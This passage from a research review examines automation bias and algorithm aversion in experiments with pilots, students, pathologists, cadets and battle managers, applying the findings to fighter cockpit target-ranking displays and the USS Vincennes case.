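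In the third case, the computer's program treated weather forecasts as certain, so it recommended a route that was poor given that the forecast might be wrong. Pilots know that forecasts can be wrong, and the researchers wanted to find out whether those who received the computer's route automatically would still use that knowledge. A ranked list of targets that ignores measurement error has the same weakness.

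In the first case, one pilot could only sketch routes himself. He drew one to the north of the storm and then one to the south. While drawing the second, he noted that the storm might drift further south than forecast, so he moved his line to allow for it. He compared the two routes and went north. A pilot with the second design had already decided to go north when he asked the computer for a route, so he could compare its answer with his own view. With the automatic design, pilots did not need to form a view before getting the computer's answer.

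Layton and colleagues concluded that the design strongly influenced both how pilots thought and how well they did, and that its effect depended on the kind of case. They found no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. With ten pilots per design, they could easily have missed a modest relationship, but the finding doesn't support the hope that experience protects pilots from the design's influence. Cummings and Guerlain later cited this experiment as evidence that keeping a human in the loop does not by itself produce better solutions.

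*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the researchers also ran the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights and follow their progress. Dispatchers, like pilots, know from their work how far to trust a forecast, so testing them could show whether computer-generated plans also influenced people outside the flight deck.

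### Status and command displays for icing

Ice on an aircraft can leave pilots much less time to explore than they had when planning a route. It may build up on the wing or the tail, and the right response to one can make the other worse, so a pilot has to know where the ice is before acting.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated landing approaches, all involving ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that gave information about the icing, and nine had a command display that recommended what to do about it. Sarter and Schroeder also varied the aid's accuracy, the pilot's familiarity with the type of icing, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

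Pilots using either the status display or the command display handled the ice better than unaided pilots when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The loss was especially large with the command display and when the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended status displays unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

That advice matters for fighter aircraft because the participants were pilots acting under time pressure. A status display shows what is wrong but leaves the pilot to work out what to do, and while doing so the pilot may notice that something does not fit. A recommendation saves the pilot that step, which might seem most useful when time is short.

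But the experiment also suggests that plain information can do harm. Pilots did worse with a wrong status display than with no display, and the same would presumably be true of a wrong identification in a fighter.

### The monitoring aid

The best-known figures on automation bias come from students flying a very simple simulated aircraft. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. If they missed a red reading, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

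Half the students also had a monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to do about them. There were 100 events over eight sessions of just over eight minutes each. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six. The researchers told students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and the map were always right, so students could have caught every mistake by checking the instruments.

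Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Besides these errors of omission, the students with the aid made errors of commission, following its wrong advice 65 per cent of the time. Only one student rejected the wrong advice on all six occasions, and nearly a quarter followed it on all six.

The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but on average students estimated the figure at 81 per cent, and they underestimated the accuracy of its advice by a similar amount. They still followed the aid against the gauges, even though they thought it was wrong almost one time in five and knew that the gauges were never wrong. Telling pilots that a ranking is fallible may therefore do little to make them check it.

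Despite all this, the students with the aid did better overall. The table gives the average number of events each group got right.

| What the aid did | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave wrong advice | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka reports the first and last rows directly. The second row is calculated from the number of events students missed, so it counts any response, even a wrong one, as noticing the event. The third is calculated by subtraction, which gives the unaided group about six out of six. That result is probably due to the scoring, since someone with no adviser cannot follow bad advice. If so, the comparison favors the unaided students, who still did worse than the aided ones.

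The totals treat all mistakes as equal. Students with the aid made about 11 fewer mistakes on the events it handled correctly and about six more on the others. But acting on wrong advice (an error of commission) may do more harm than pressing a button late. By the figures in the table, the unaided group does better once an error of commission counts for more than about 2.3 ordinary mistakes. In a cockpit, missing a hostile aircraft can also be fatal, so the weighting could go either way. Anyone claiming that an aid like this improves performance must first decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

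Whether the aid appears to help or harm also depends on how often the researchers make it fail. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, and every mistake counted equally, its advantage would have disappeared once it failed on about 20 events in 100 instead of 12. This is only a rough guide, because students might well have checked a worse aid more often.

The results did not support the common argument that an aid monitoring the gauges leaves more attention for flying. Students with the aid kept their symbol on the target no better than those without it, found the experiment just as difficult, and reported making as much effort.

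### What carries over to a fighter cockpit

These experiments used different tasks and participants, and their results mostly agree. Correct advice helps, usually by making people faster or more accurate, and wrong advice can leave them worse off than no advice. Both studies that compared a recommendation with an information display found that a wrong recommendation did more harm, although Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found the difference only at the higher level of reliability. Both studies were small, one with 18 participants and the other with nine pilots in each group, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any single result.

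Only the Tomahawk experiment isolated the effect of ranking options, and its participants were students marking a sheet of paper. The icing and monitoring aids recommended an action, and the flight-planning computer proposed a route. A fighter display that marks one target is much like these systems. A list with no favourite may have a weaker effect. The Tomahawk experiment is weak evidence on that question because its darkest circle marked a favourite.

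The experimenters also needed to know the right answer to count mistakes. They could define it because they had written the scenario, and they generally gave participants the means to find it. A fighter pilot may have no reliable gauge to check the ranking against, and two competent pilots may disagree about which target should come first. Some wrong rankings would then go undetected however carefully the pilot checked. Researchers who measured how often pilots follow a ranking would also learn little about whether the pilots should have followed it.

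The pilots in these studies flew airliners or simulated approaches in ice, and none were under fire. Military pilots train together on their own equipment for far longer than an hour and a half, and they might learn where a particular system tends to fail. They might also grow used to a system that is nearly always right, which these tests of recommendations could not reproduce because the longest lasted a few hours.

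The studies are also old. The flight-planning experiment dates from 1994 and the newest, on surveillance assets, from 2014. Their software worked from fixed formulas or from faults that the researchers had scripted. A learned model, such as the one Lockheed Martin flew on the F-35 in 2026, may fail less often but in ways harder to predict. No published experiment since 2025 seems to have repeated the Tomahawk comparison with fighter pilots and a working display, so we don't know whether a ranked list would mislead them as it apparently misled the students.

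## Why the first suggestion attracts attention and escapes checking

The experiments with missiles, storms and icing measured right and wrong answers but gave only hints of how the errors arose. A pilot who attacks the wrong aircraft because the display marked it may never have looked properly at the others. The pilot may also have looked at all of them while already assuming that the marked one was the most dangerous, or begun to check the mark and stopped too soon. The difference matters because clearer evidence doesn't help a pilot who never looks at it. Researchers have studied each of these failures, though mostly with students, soldiers and medical staff.

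### Where the eye goes first

A person looking for one object among many similar ones usually has to inspect them one at a time, and on average finds it about halfway through. The search takes roughly

search time = a + nT/2

where n is the number of other objects, T is the time needed to inspect one and rule it out, and a is the time needed to confirm the find and respond. A perfect cue, such as an arrow to the right object, reduces this to a + T. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give figures from an earlier experiment, in which a cue cut the time to find an object in a room from 10 seconds to 5. They put a at 4.6 seconds and T at 0.29. So once the cue has removed the search, nearly all the remaining time goes on confirming and responding, and anyone who wants to be much faster still has to confirm less carefully.

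Their 2023 experiment tested what happens when the cue is wrong. The participants were 56 psychology students, who wore a headset that overlays images on the real world. The room held 48 objects built from coloured toy blocks, many of them alike. Before each search, the student studied a picture of the target for five seconds. The student then searched without help or with one of three cues:

- an arrow that kept pointing at the suggested object as the student's head turned
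- a small map of the room, seen from above, with a box around the suggested object
- a picture of the target, which stayed in view but gave no location

The cues were always right for half the students and failed in 17 per cent of searches for the other half. In those searches the target was not in the room, and the arrow and the map indicated a lookalike. The correct response was to select a blue block that stood for "not present". The researchers had warned the second group that the cues might not be fully reliable.

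When the arrow was right, students chose the correct object 89 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent without any cue, and they were about 10 seconds faster. When the arrow was wrong, their accuracy fell to 13 per cent. The map gave nearly the same result. With the picture, students were slower than with no cue, but their accuracy fell less, from 80 per cent when the picture was right to 43 per cent when it was wrong.

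The arrow therefore helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Some of the gap between the arrow and the picture has a simpler cause, since the picture still showed the correct target in the failed searches and so was never wrong in the way the arrow was. Students with the picture also didn't have to compare an object with a fading memory. The arrow can't be assumed to have caused every error, because students without a cue might also have chosen the lookalike, and the researchers give no separate figure for that.

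A box around a contact on a pilot's display, like the arrow and the map, shows the pilot where to look but provides nothing to compare the contact with.

### What happens to unmarked objects

A cue can also do harm when it is right, by drawing attention away from something more important. Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, had soldiers look for hostile targets with a cue that was right 85 per cent of the time. Some soldiers saw the cue as an arrow in a headset, and others on a hand-held display. According to Warden and colleagues, the headset arrow helped more when it was right and did more harm when it pointed to something that was not a target. In this experiment and a later one by Yeh, Wickens and others, headset cues also made soldiers less likely to detect high-priority threats that had no cue.

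A pilot who concentrates on a marked aircraft may fail to notice a more dangerous one. Researchers call this attentional tunnelling, and for a pilot it may be a worse problem than a wrong mark. This error of omission can occur even when the marked aircraft is a real enemy and the pilot deals with it competently, so making the mark more accurate would not prevent it.

Research on head-up displays, which project symbols onto glass in front of the pilot, is more directly relevant to pilots. A meta-analysis found that symbols lined up with the world outside helped with the things they depicted, but people were worse at detecting outside events that the display did not show.

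The unmarked object may also be a civilian. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, describe their earlier experiment for the US Army, in which people acted as the gunner of an armoured vehicle while handling a ground robot. Reliable alerts gave the direction of hostile targets but did not flag neutral ones. With the alerts, participants found more hostile targets and significantly fewer neutral ones.

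When the software marks a target as the priority, the pilot is less likely to notice, for example, a civil aircraft behind it. This weakens the common defence of priority suggestions that the pilot will account for whatever the software leaves out.

### The suggestion as a starting point

A pilot who does inspect the other contacts may still judge them in light of the suggestion. This would be an example of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. In 1974, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number could shift people's estimates towards it.

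Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for anchoring among 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI program's estimate on the screen. The estimates came from a working program, and the researchers did not invent its errors. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

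The researchers then worked out how much weight each number had in the final answer. Leaving out a constant, the result was

final estimate = 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

The participants gave the program's estimates almost as much weight as their own. When the program's estimate was worse, they gave it less weight but still failed to disregard it.

Moving towards advice can be sensible. If two estimates are independent and equally good, it makes sense to average them, which gives each a weight of 0.5. The advice also reduced the participants' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

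The harm appears when a yes-or-no decision depends on the estimate. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates 20 per cent and the program estimates 40, a compromise of 30 puts the sample above the threshold. In 38 of the 560 aided judgements, or about 7 per cent, a participant moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, in agreement with a wrong AI estimate. The program corrected a participant's mistake in fewer cases, 29, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

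These figures probably exaggerate the program's influence, because nobody repeated the task without it. People who estimate the same image twice seldom give the same number, so some of the 38 might have changed sides anyway. And if the program's answers and careful second estimates both tend towards the truth, they will partly agree even when the person hasn't seen the program's answer.

The weights don't apply in a cockpit, since a pilot cannot attack a point halfway between two aircraft. But before choosing, a pilot has to judge how dangerous each contact is, which is a matter of degree, and a small shift in that judgment can lead the pilot to attack a contact instead of watching it. The participants were also professionals doing familiar work. Those with more experience relied on the program less, but experience did not remove the effect.

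The pathologists had already made their own estimate of each image, but a pilot may see the mark before forming any view, like the airline pilots whose computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a storm. That could make the anchoring effect stronger, although no experiment here tests it.

### Why checking stops early

In research on automation, complacency means watching an automated process less closely than one should. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that it overlaps with automation bias and that attention is central to both. In their model, the system's properties and the person's other tasks and attitude to technology all affect how much attention is left for the underlying information. A person who checks less and sees nothing go wrong has no reason to start checking again, but noticing an error makes them trust the system less and check more closely.

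The second half of that process works only if the person notices the mistake. A pilot who attacks a harmless aircraft on the software's advice and never learns it was harmless will remember the advice as a success.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded what people look at before they accept advice. They had 56 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen students worked without an aid, and the other 42 had one that named the fault. For some of the 42, the aid also listed the necessary actions or carried them out once the student agreed.

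Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the researchers knew which ones each student had opened. They told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Among the 14 who worked alone, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

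Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened every one, so the contradiction had been on their screens, but they still ordered the wrong repair. Students who caught the mistake spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual.

After a second experiment, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch distinguished three ways people accept wrong advice. A person may check too little, may see that the evidence contradicts the aid and decide to trust the aid anyway, or may look at the evidence without taking it in. A log of which displays a pilot opened would reveal only the first.

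The number of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly with how much the aid did. In groups of 14, six followed it when the aid only named the fault, seven when it also recommended actions, and five when it could carry them out. This may not contradict the icing experiment, where a display that recommended actions did more harm than one that gave information, because the groups here were small and all three received the wrong diagnosis.

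Over time, the students also checked less widely. They kept opening about 93 per cent of the strictly necessary readings but opened fewer of the others that might have been useful. This was efficient in a simulation where the researchers knew which readings were necessary. No list of necessary readings exists for a pilot judging another crew's intent, so the pilot may stop checking one that matters.

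In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a period of reliable service did. In earlier studies with the same type of task, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its advice without proper checks.

### High reliability and unnoticed errors

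A very reliable aid can therefore leave its user poorly prepared for when it fails. The invented figures below compare three systems, each giving 1,000 suggestions.

| Suggestions that are right | Wrong suggestions | Share the pilot catches | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 70% | 60 |
| 90% | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| 99% | 10 | 20% | 8 |

Pilots have an 80 per cent chance of missing a wrong suggestion from the best system, compared with 30 per cent for the worst. The best system is still by far the safest because it makes so few mistakes. The total number of missed mistakes rises only if checking declines faster than the system improves, as it does here between 80 and 90 per cent accuracy.

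The pilot may have good reason to check a more reliable system less, so checking less is not in itself automation bias. Suppose a check takes five seconds and always catches a mistake if there is one. The pilot then finds one mistake for every 25 seconds of checking with the worst system and one for every 500 seconds with the best, while still having to fly the aircraft.

But the pilot doesn't know exactly how accurate the aid is, and a run of correct suggestions is weaker evidence than it seems. An aid that is right 90 per cent of the time has about a 15 per cent chance of getting 18 cases in a row right, as the life-support aid did. Accuracy also varies with conditions. A ranking that works well in exercises may do worse against an enemy who is trying to deceive it, and the pilot's confidence will come from the exercises.

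The evidence for this effect is not uniform. Warden and colleagues cite work showing that people become more likely to go along with an aid's failures as its reliability rises, but they also cite a luggage-screening experiment as a possible exception. In their own experiment, warning students that the cues might be wrong did not make them noticeably more careful overall. These students searched as fast on average as those who had been promised perfect cues, although they slowed down somewhat when the cue failed.

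### False alarms and misses

Two aids can have the same overall reliability but fail in opposite ways. A program that raises alerts needs a threshold for how much evidence triggers one. With a low threshold, it misses few threats but gives many false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but causes the program to miss more threats.

In their 2008 experiment, Chen and Terrence split 24 university students into two equal groups and gave each group a different type of aid. Each student again worked as a gunner while handling a robot and answering questions over a simulated radio. A dot on the screen or a vibration at the waist indicated the direction of a suspected hostile target. Each type of aid was right in 12 of 20 cases.

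| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile target, alert | 10 | 2 |
| Hostile target, no alert | 0 | 8 |
| No hostile target, alert | 8 | 0 |
| No hostile target, no alert | 2 | 10 |
| Alerts that were right | 10 of 18 | 2 of 2 |
| Silences that were right | 2 of 2 | 10 of 18 |

Students using the first aid could trust its silence but not its alerts. The second aid's alerts were always right, but its silence was right only slightly more than half the time. In theory, false alarms should teach people to ignore alerts, and misses should teach them to keep looking for themselves, which takes attention from their other work. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether the two effects are separate. In one from 2007, false alarms also made people less willing to trust silence.

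On average, the students found 66 per cent of the hostile targets with the aid prone to false alarms and 55 per cent with the one prone to misses. Before the test, they had rated in a questionnaire how well they focus and switch attention. Those who rated themselves highly did better with the aid prone to misses. They kept searching on their own, but with the other aid they ignored many correct alerts. Those with low ratings did better with the aid prone to false alarms. They followed the alerts, which worked well when every hostile target had one and badly when eight out of ten did not.

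The experiment had only 24 students in four groups, so it can guide further research but is no basis for selecting pilots. A reliability of 60 per cent is also very low. Wickens and Dixon (2005) reviewed earlier studies and found that an aid with a reliability below about 70 per cent tends to be worse than no aid. Even so, the experiment shows why a single reliability figure is not enough for a pilot, who also needs to know whether to doubt the marks or the absence of marks.

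Unlike an alert, a ranked list has no threshold, so it puts some contact first even in quiet airspace. If the pilot reads that top place as a warning, it is a false alarm. A pilot who learns to disregard the top place may also disregard it in a real attack. A low place can work like the absence of an alert and suggest that a contact needs no attention.

### Time pressure

Some experiments, including the one on planning Tomahawk missions, have found that people rely more on advice when they are in a hurry. In the pathology experiment, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, for ignoring the program, to 1, for adopting its answer. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

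The number of harmful changes did not rise, however. Wrong advice led people to abandon a correct judgement in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. The resulting estimates were off by 28 percentage points under time pressure and by 19 without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, chance could easily account for the difference.

Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and others in which time pressure increased dependence on automation, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which it reduced it. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others, one group had an aid that only gave advice, and another had an aid that would act by itself unless they vetoed it in time. The second group spent longer checking the aid's diagnoses. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch warn that differences in time pressure and the effects of practice make that result hard to interpret.

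Differences between the tasks may partly explain the conflict. Following advice saves time only if it is quicker than judging for oneself. A pilot can follow a box around a target at a glance, but might ignore a plan that takes longer to read than the situation takes to understand.

Checking can also take too long. In the headset experiment, students who rejected a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 11. Part of the delay came from the task, since making sure that the target was absent could mean inspecting all 48 objects, at an estimated 0.4 seconds each. A pilot with six contacts has fewer to inspect but may have only a few seconds. If that is too short for an adequate check, the pilot has to accept or reject the suggestion without knowing whether it is right.

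## How often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

A pilot who has no time to check a suggestion may follow wrong advice or reject right advice. Most of the experiments described so far counted only how often people followed wrong advice. Designers also need to know how often people reject right advice, because a warning that makes pilots more sceptical may lead them to reject more of both. Designers need both rates to work out whether a pilot's check improves on the software's own choice.

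### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tried to measure both errors. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take part in an online experiment, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with the 702 respondents to a 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The survey covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, and Horowitz and Kahn had used it for *Bending the automation bias curve* (2024).

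Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture.

In most rounds, the participant gave an answer, received advice, and could then keep the first answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser to the participant as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested.

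The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those the picture contained enough information to expose wrong advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 1,000 such experiments. Both percentages are shares of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it.

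A separate regression covered 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. It estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time (plausible range 4.4 to 12.1 per cent) and the public 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3 per cent).

### Did they really reject right advice so often?

The published counts cast doubt on Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and that cadets were no better than the public in this respect.

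The researchers say they analysed only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis probably includes nearly every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected right advice. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions used AI advice, which should give about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The table has 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, close to the 1,592 reported.

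The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often cadets accepted right advice when their first answer was wrong. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so about 258 of the cadets' rounds should have had right advice. Cadets kept their first answer in 229 of these and changed it in about 29. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well before seeing the advice in the test, their first answer was wrong in about 59 of the 258 rounds, and they accepted the right advice in roughly half of those.

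The public scored only 52 per cent in the practice rounds. By the same method, they started with a wrong answer in about 382 of 796 rounds and accepted the correction in 78, or about a fifth. On these estimates, cadets were considerably more willing than the public to accept right advice. Kahn and colleagues had predicted this and believed that their results contradicted it. These estimates are uncertain because the practice rounds had no time limit. Only the number of people whose first answers were wrong could settle the matter, and until someone publishes it, the figures of 44 and 45 per cent are poor evidence of algorithm aversion.

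### What explains the difference between the groups

The public's practice score was barely better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the apparent automation bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer. The groups still differed after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

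Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The earlier paper by Horowitz and Kahn reported that automation bias varied with people's experience of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. Cadets knew more about AI than the public did, so they might have been past that stage. But in the 2026 regression, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in ways unrelated to military education. Cadets came from one country rather than nine, more of them studied science or engineering, and they took the test three years later, after AI tools had become much more common.

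The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The advice in the experiment was right about half the time, whatever the cadets were told about testing. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets were right to put more trust in advisers described as tested, and outside an experiment a record of testing is a good reason to trust a system. But a false assurance of testing would probably influence cadets as much as a true one.

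The study applies only partly to the cockpit. Its participants were officers in training answering a survey, and their errors had no consequences. Their task was combat identification, a choice between two labels, and they never saw a ranked list. Like the pathologists in the anchoring experiment, they gave their own answer before the advice appeared, which a pilot may not get to do. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could not revise their answers in rounds without advice.

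### Operators of unmanned aircraft

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested people whose work is closer to a pilot's. Their participants were 22 US Army operators of the Shadow and Gray Eagle unmanned aircraft, averaging about six years' experience. Each operator spent an hour in the Army's simulator looking for an important target in a busy civilian area. Meanwhile, an aid raised alerts about armoured personnel carriers, and the operator had to confirm or deny each one before it disappeared. The aid's alerts were right 90 per cent of the time for 11 operators and 70 per cent of the time for the other 11.

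Two standard questionnaires found no difference in how much the groups trusted the aid. On individual questions, operators with the better aid rated it as more consistent and were more willing to believe it over themselves when unsure. But comparing answers to many questions will produce some differences by chance, and Wilson and colleagues concluded that varying the reliability had not produced the difference in trust they wanted. They had planned to test 34 operators, but pandemic restrictions prevented it.

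The researchers used video and screen recordings to track how operators used the aid, but they did not publish how many false alerts the operators confirmed or how many true ones they dismissed. The study therefore offers little evidence on how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice, even though its participants are among the most relevant available. It does suggest that an hour may be too short for experienced operators to form clearly different opinions of an aid that is wrong 10 per cent of the time and one that is wrong 30 per cent.

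The most tired operators, who had come to the laboratory after a working day of more than 12 hours, trusted the better aid more and the worse aid less than their fresher colleagues did. This goes against the idea that tired people rely on a machine regardless of its quality. But the analysis split 22 people into six groups, so a few individuals could have produced the pattern.

Wilson and colleagues also give a real-world example of algorithm aversion. Some Shadow operators reject the aircraft's highly reliable automatic landing and land it by hand, which requires a long checklist and increases the risk of human error.

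### The Air Force's experiments with battle managers

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a command post, worked with software that companies and an Air Force team had written for each event. The results have attracted attention because they seem to show the software outperforming military professionals.

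The first experiment took place in April, with American and Canadian staff. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) quotes an officer who credits the software with faster and better decisions, but gives no figures. The Air Force later claimed that AI had made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

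In the second experiment, on weapon assignment, the software had to find the best available weapon system for a target that someone had already identified. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that it produced recommendations in less than ten seconds, with accuracy "on par with human performance". In one case, 70 per cent of a program's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent.

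In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's plans would work. Its mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Reviewers need more expertise to notice such mistakes than to notice absurd ones. Claude attributed the mistakes to developers having only two weeks to write the programs, and he expected later versions to do better.

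*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third experiment, in September, 97 per cent of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid. Human staff took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had put participants under time pressure and deliberately chosen problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Some participants were fairly junior, and all of them worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The 97 per cent came from one of several programs, and its developers had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written briefings for it beforehand. Ohlund considered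 none of the companies' programs ready for operational use.

These are the Air Force's own figures, and its accounts leave out who judged the plans and by what rules. The figures compare the quality of plans written by software and by people, but don't show how often a battle manager approved a bad plan or rejected a good one. In the second experiment, the Air Force's human-performance researchers collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork that might provide those rates, but the published accounts don't include them. One participant in the third experiment, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions". She used them as a starting point and said that this increased her trust in the software. Nothing published shows whether she and her colleagues found the faulty 20 per cent.

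### USS Vincennes

Kahn and colleagues argue that rejecting right advice can do as much harm as following wrong advice, and cite the case of USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was carrying about 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

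The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) indicates that the crew, not the Aegis system, labeled the airliner as hostile. One operator entered it as "unknown-assumed enemy" after it left the coast, and another later tagged it on the large display as an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. In an endorsement to the report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

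Aegis had accurate data consistent with an airliner. The aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the missile hit it, and its transponder sent the code that the control tower had assigned. But the data did not prove that it was an airliner, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the same type of code and flew along civil air routes.

The crew first believed the aircraft was an F-14 because a separate device briefly showed a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14s. The device did not follow a moving aircraft automatically, and the operator had pointed it at the airport, which the military also used, so it may have picked up a different aircraft. If so, the crew's first mistake was to trust an instrument reading too much, which is closer to automation bias than to algorithm aversion.

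The crew later disregarded good data. As the airliner approached, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking his console. Medical specialists who studied the crew suggested that people convinced they are under attack may misperceive information that does not fit that belief. One officer stood up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the possible threat.

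The investigating officer thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. Crowe doubted the correct altitude would have changed the outcome, because the aircraft was still flying towards the ship and not answering warnings. The American military was investigating itself, and it did not have the airliner's flight recorder.

So the case shows a crew disregarding accurate data from its equipment, but not rejecting a correct recommendation, because no system had recommended anything or identified the aircraft as civilian. The case also doesn't show that a ranking program would have helped. A program that used the crew's labels as inputs would have treated the airliner as a hostile fighter flying straight at the ship, and would probably have ranked it at or near the top of its list.

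### When a human check helps

A simple formula shows how the two kinds of error combine. It needs three numbers:

- r is the system's reliability.
- a is the share of right suggestions that the pilot wrongly overrules.
- d is the share of wrong suggestions that the pilot replaces with the right choice.

The final choice is right if the suggestion was right and the pilot kept it, or if the suggestion was wrong and the pilot corrected it. The share of right choices is therefore

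joint accuracy = r(1 − a) + (1 − r)d

The software alone would be right in a share r of cases. The pilot's check improves on that if the gain from corrections, (1 − r)d, is larger than the loss from wrongly overruling the software, ra. Rearranged, the condition is

d/a > r/(1 − r)

Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time, and a pilot wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its right suggestions and corrects 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 suggestions, the pilot keeps an average of 85.5 of the 90 right ones and corrects three of the ten wrong ones. That makes 88.5 right choices, fewer than the 90 the software would have made alone. If the pilot corrects 60 per cent of the wrong suggestions, the total rises to 91.5. With this system, the pilot's check improves the result only if the percentage of wrong suggestions corrected is more than nine times the percentage of right suggestions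 overruled.

The required ratio rises steeply as the software improves.

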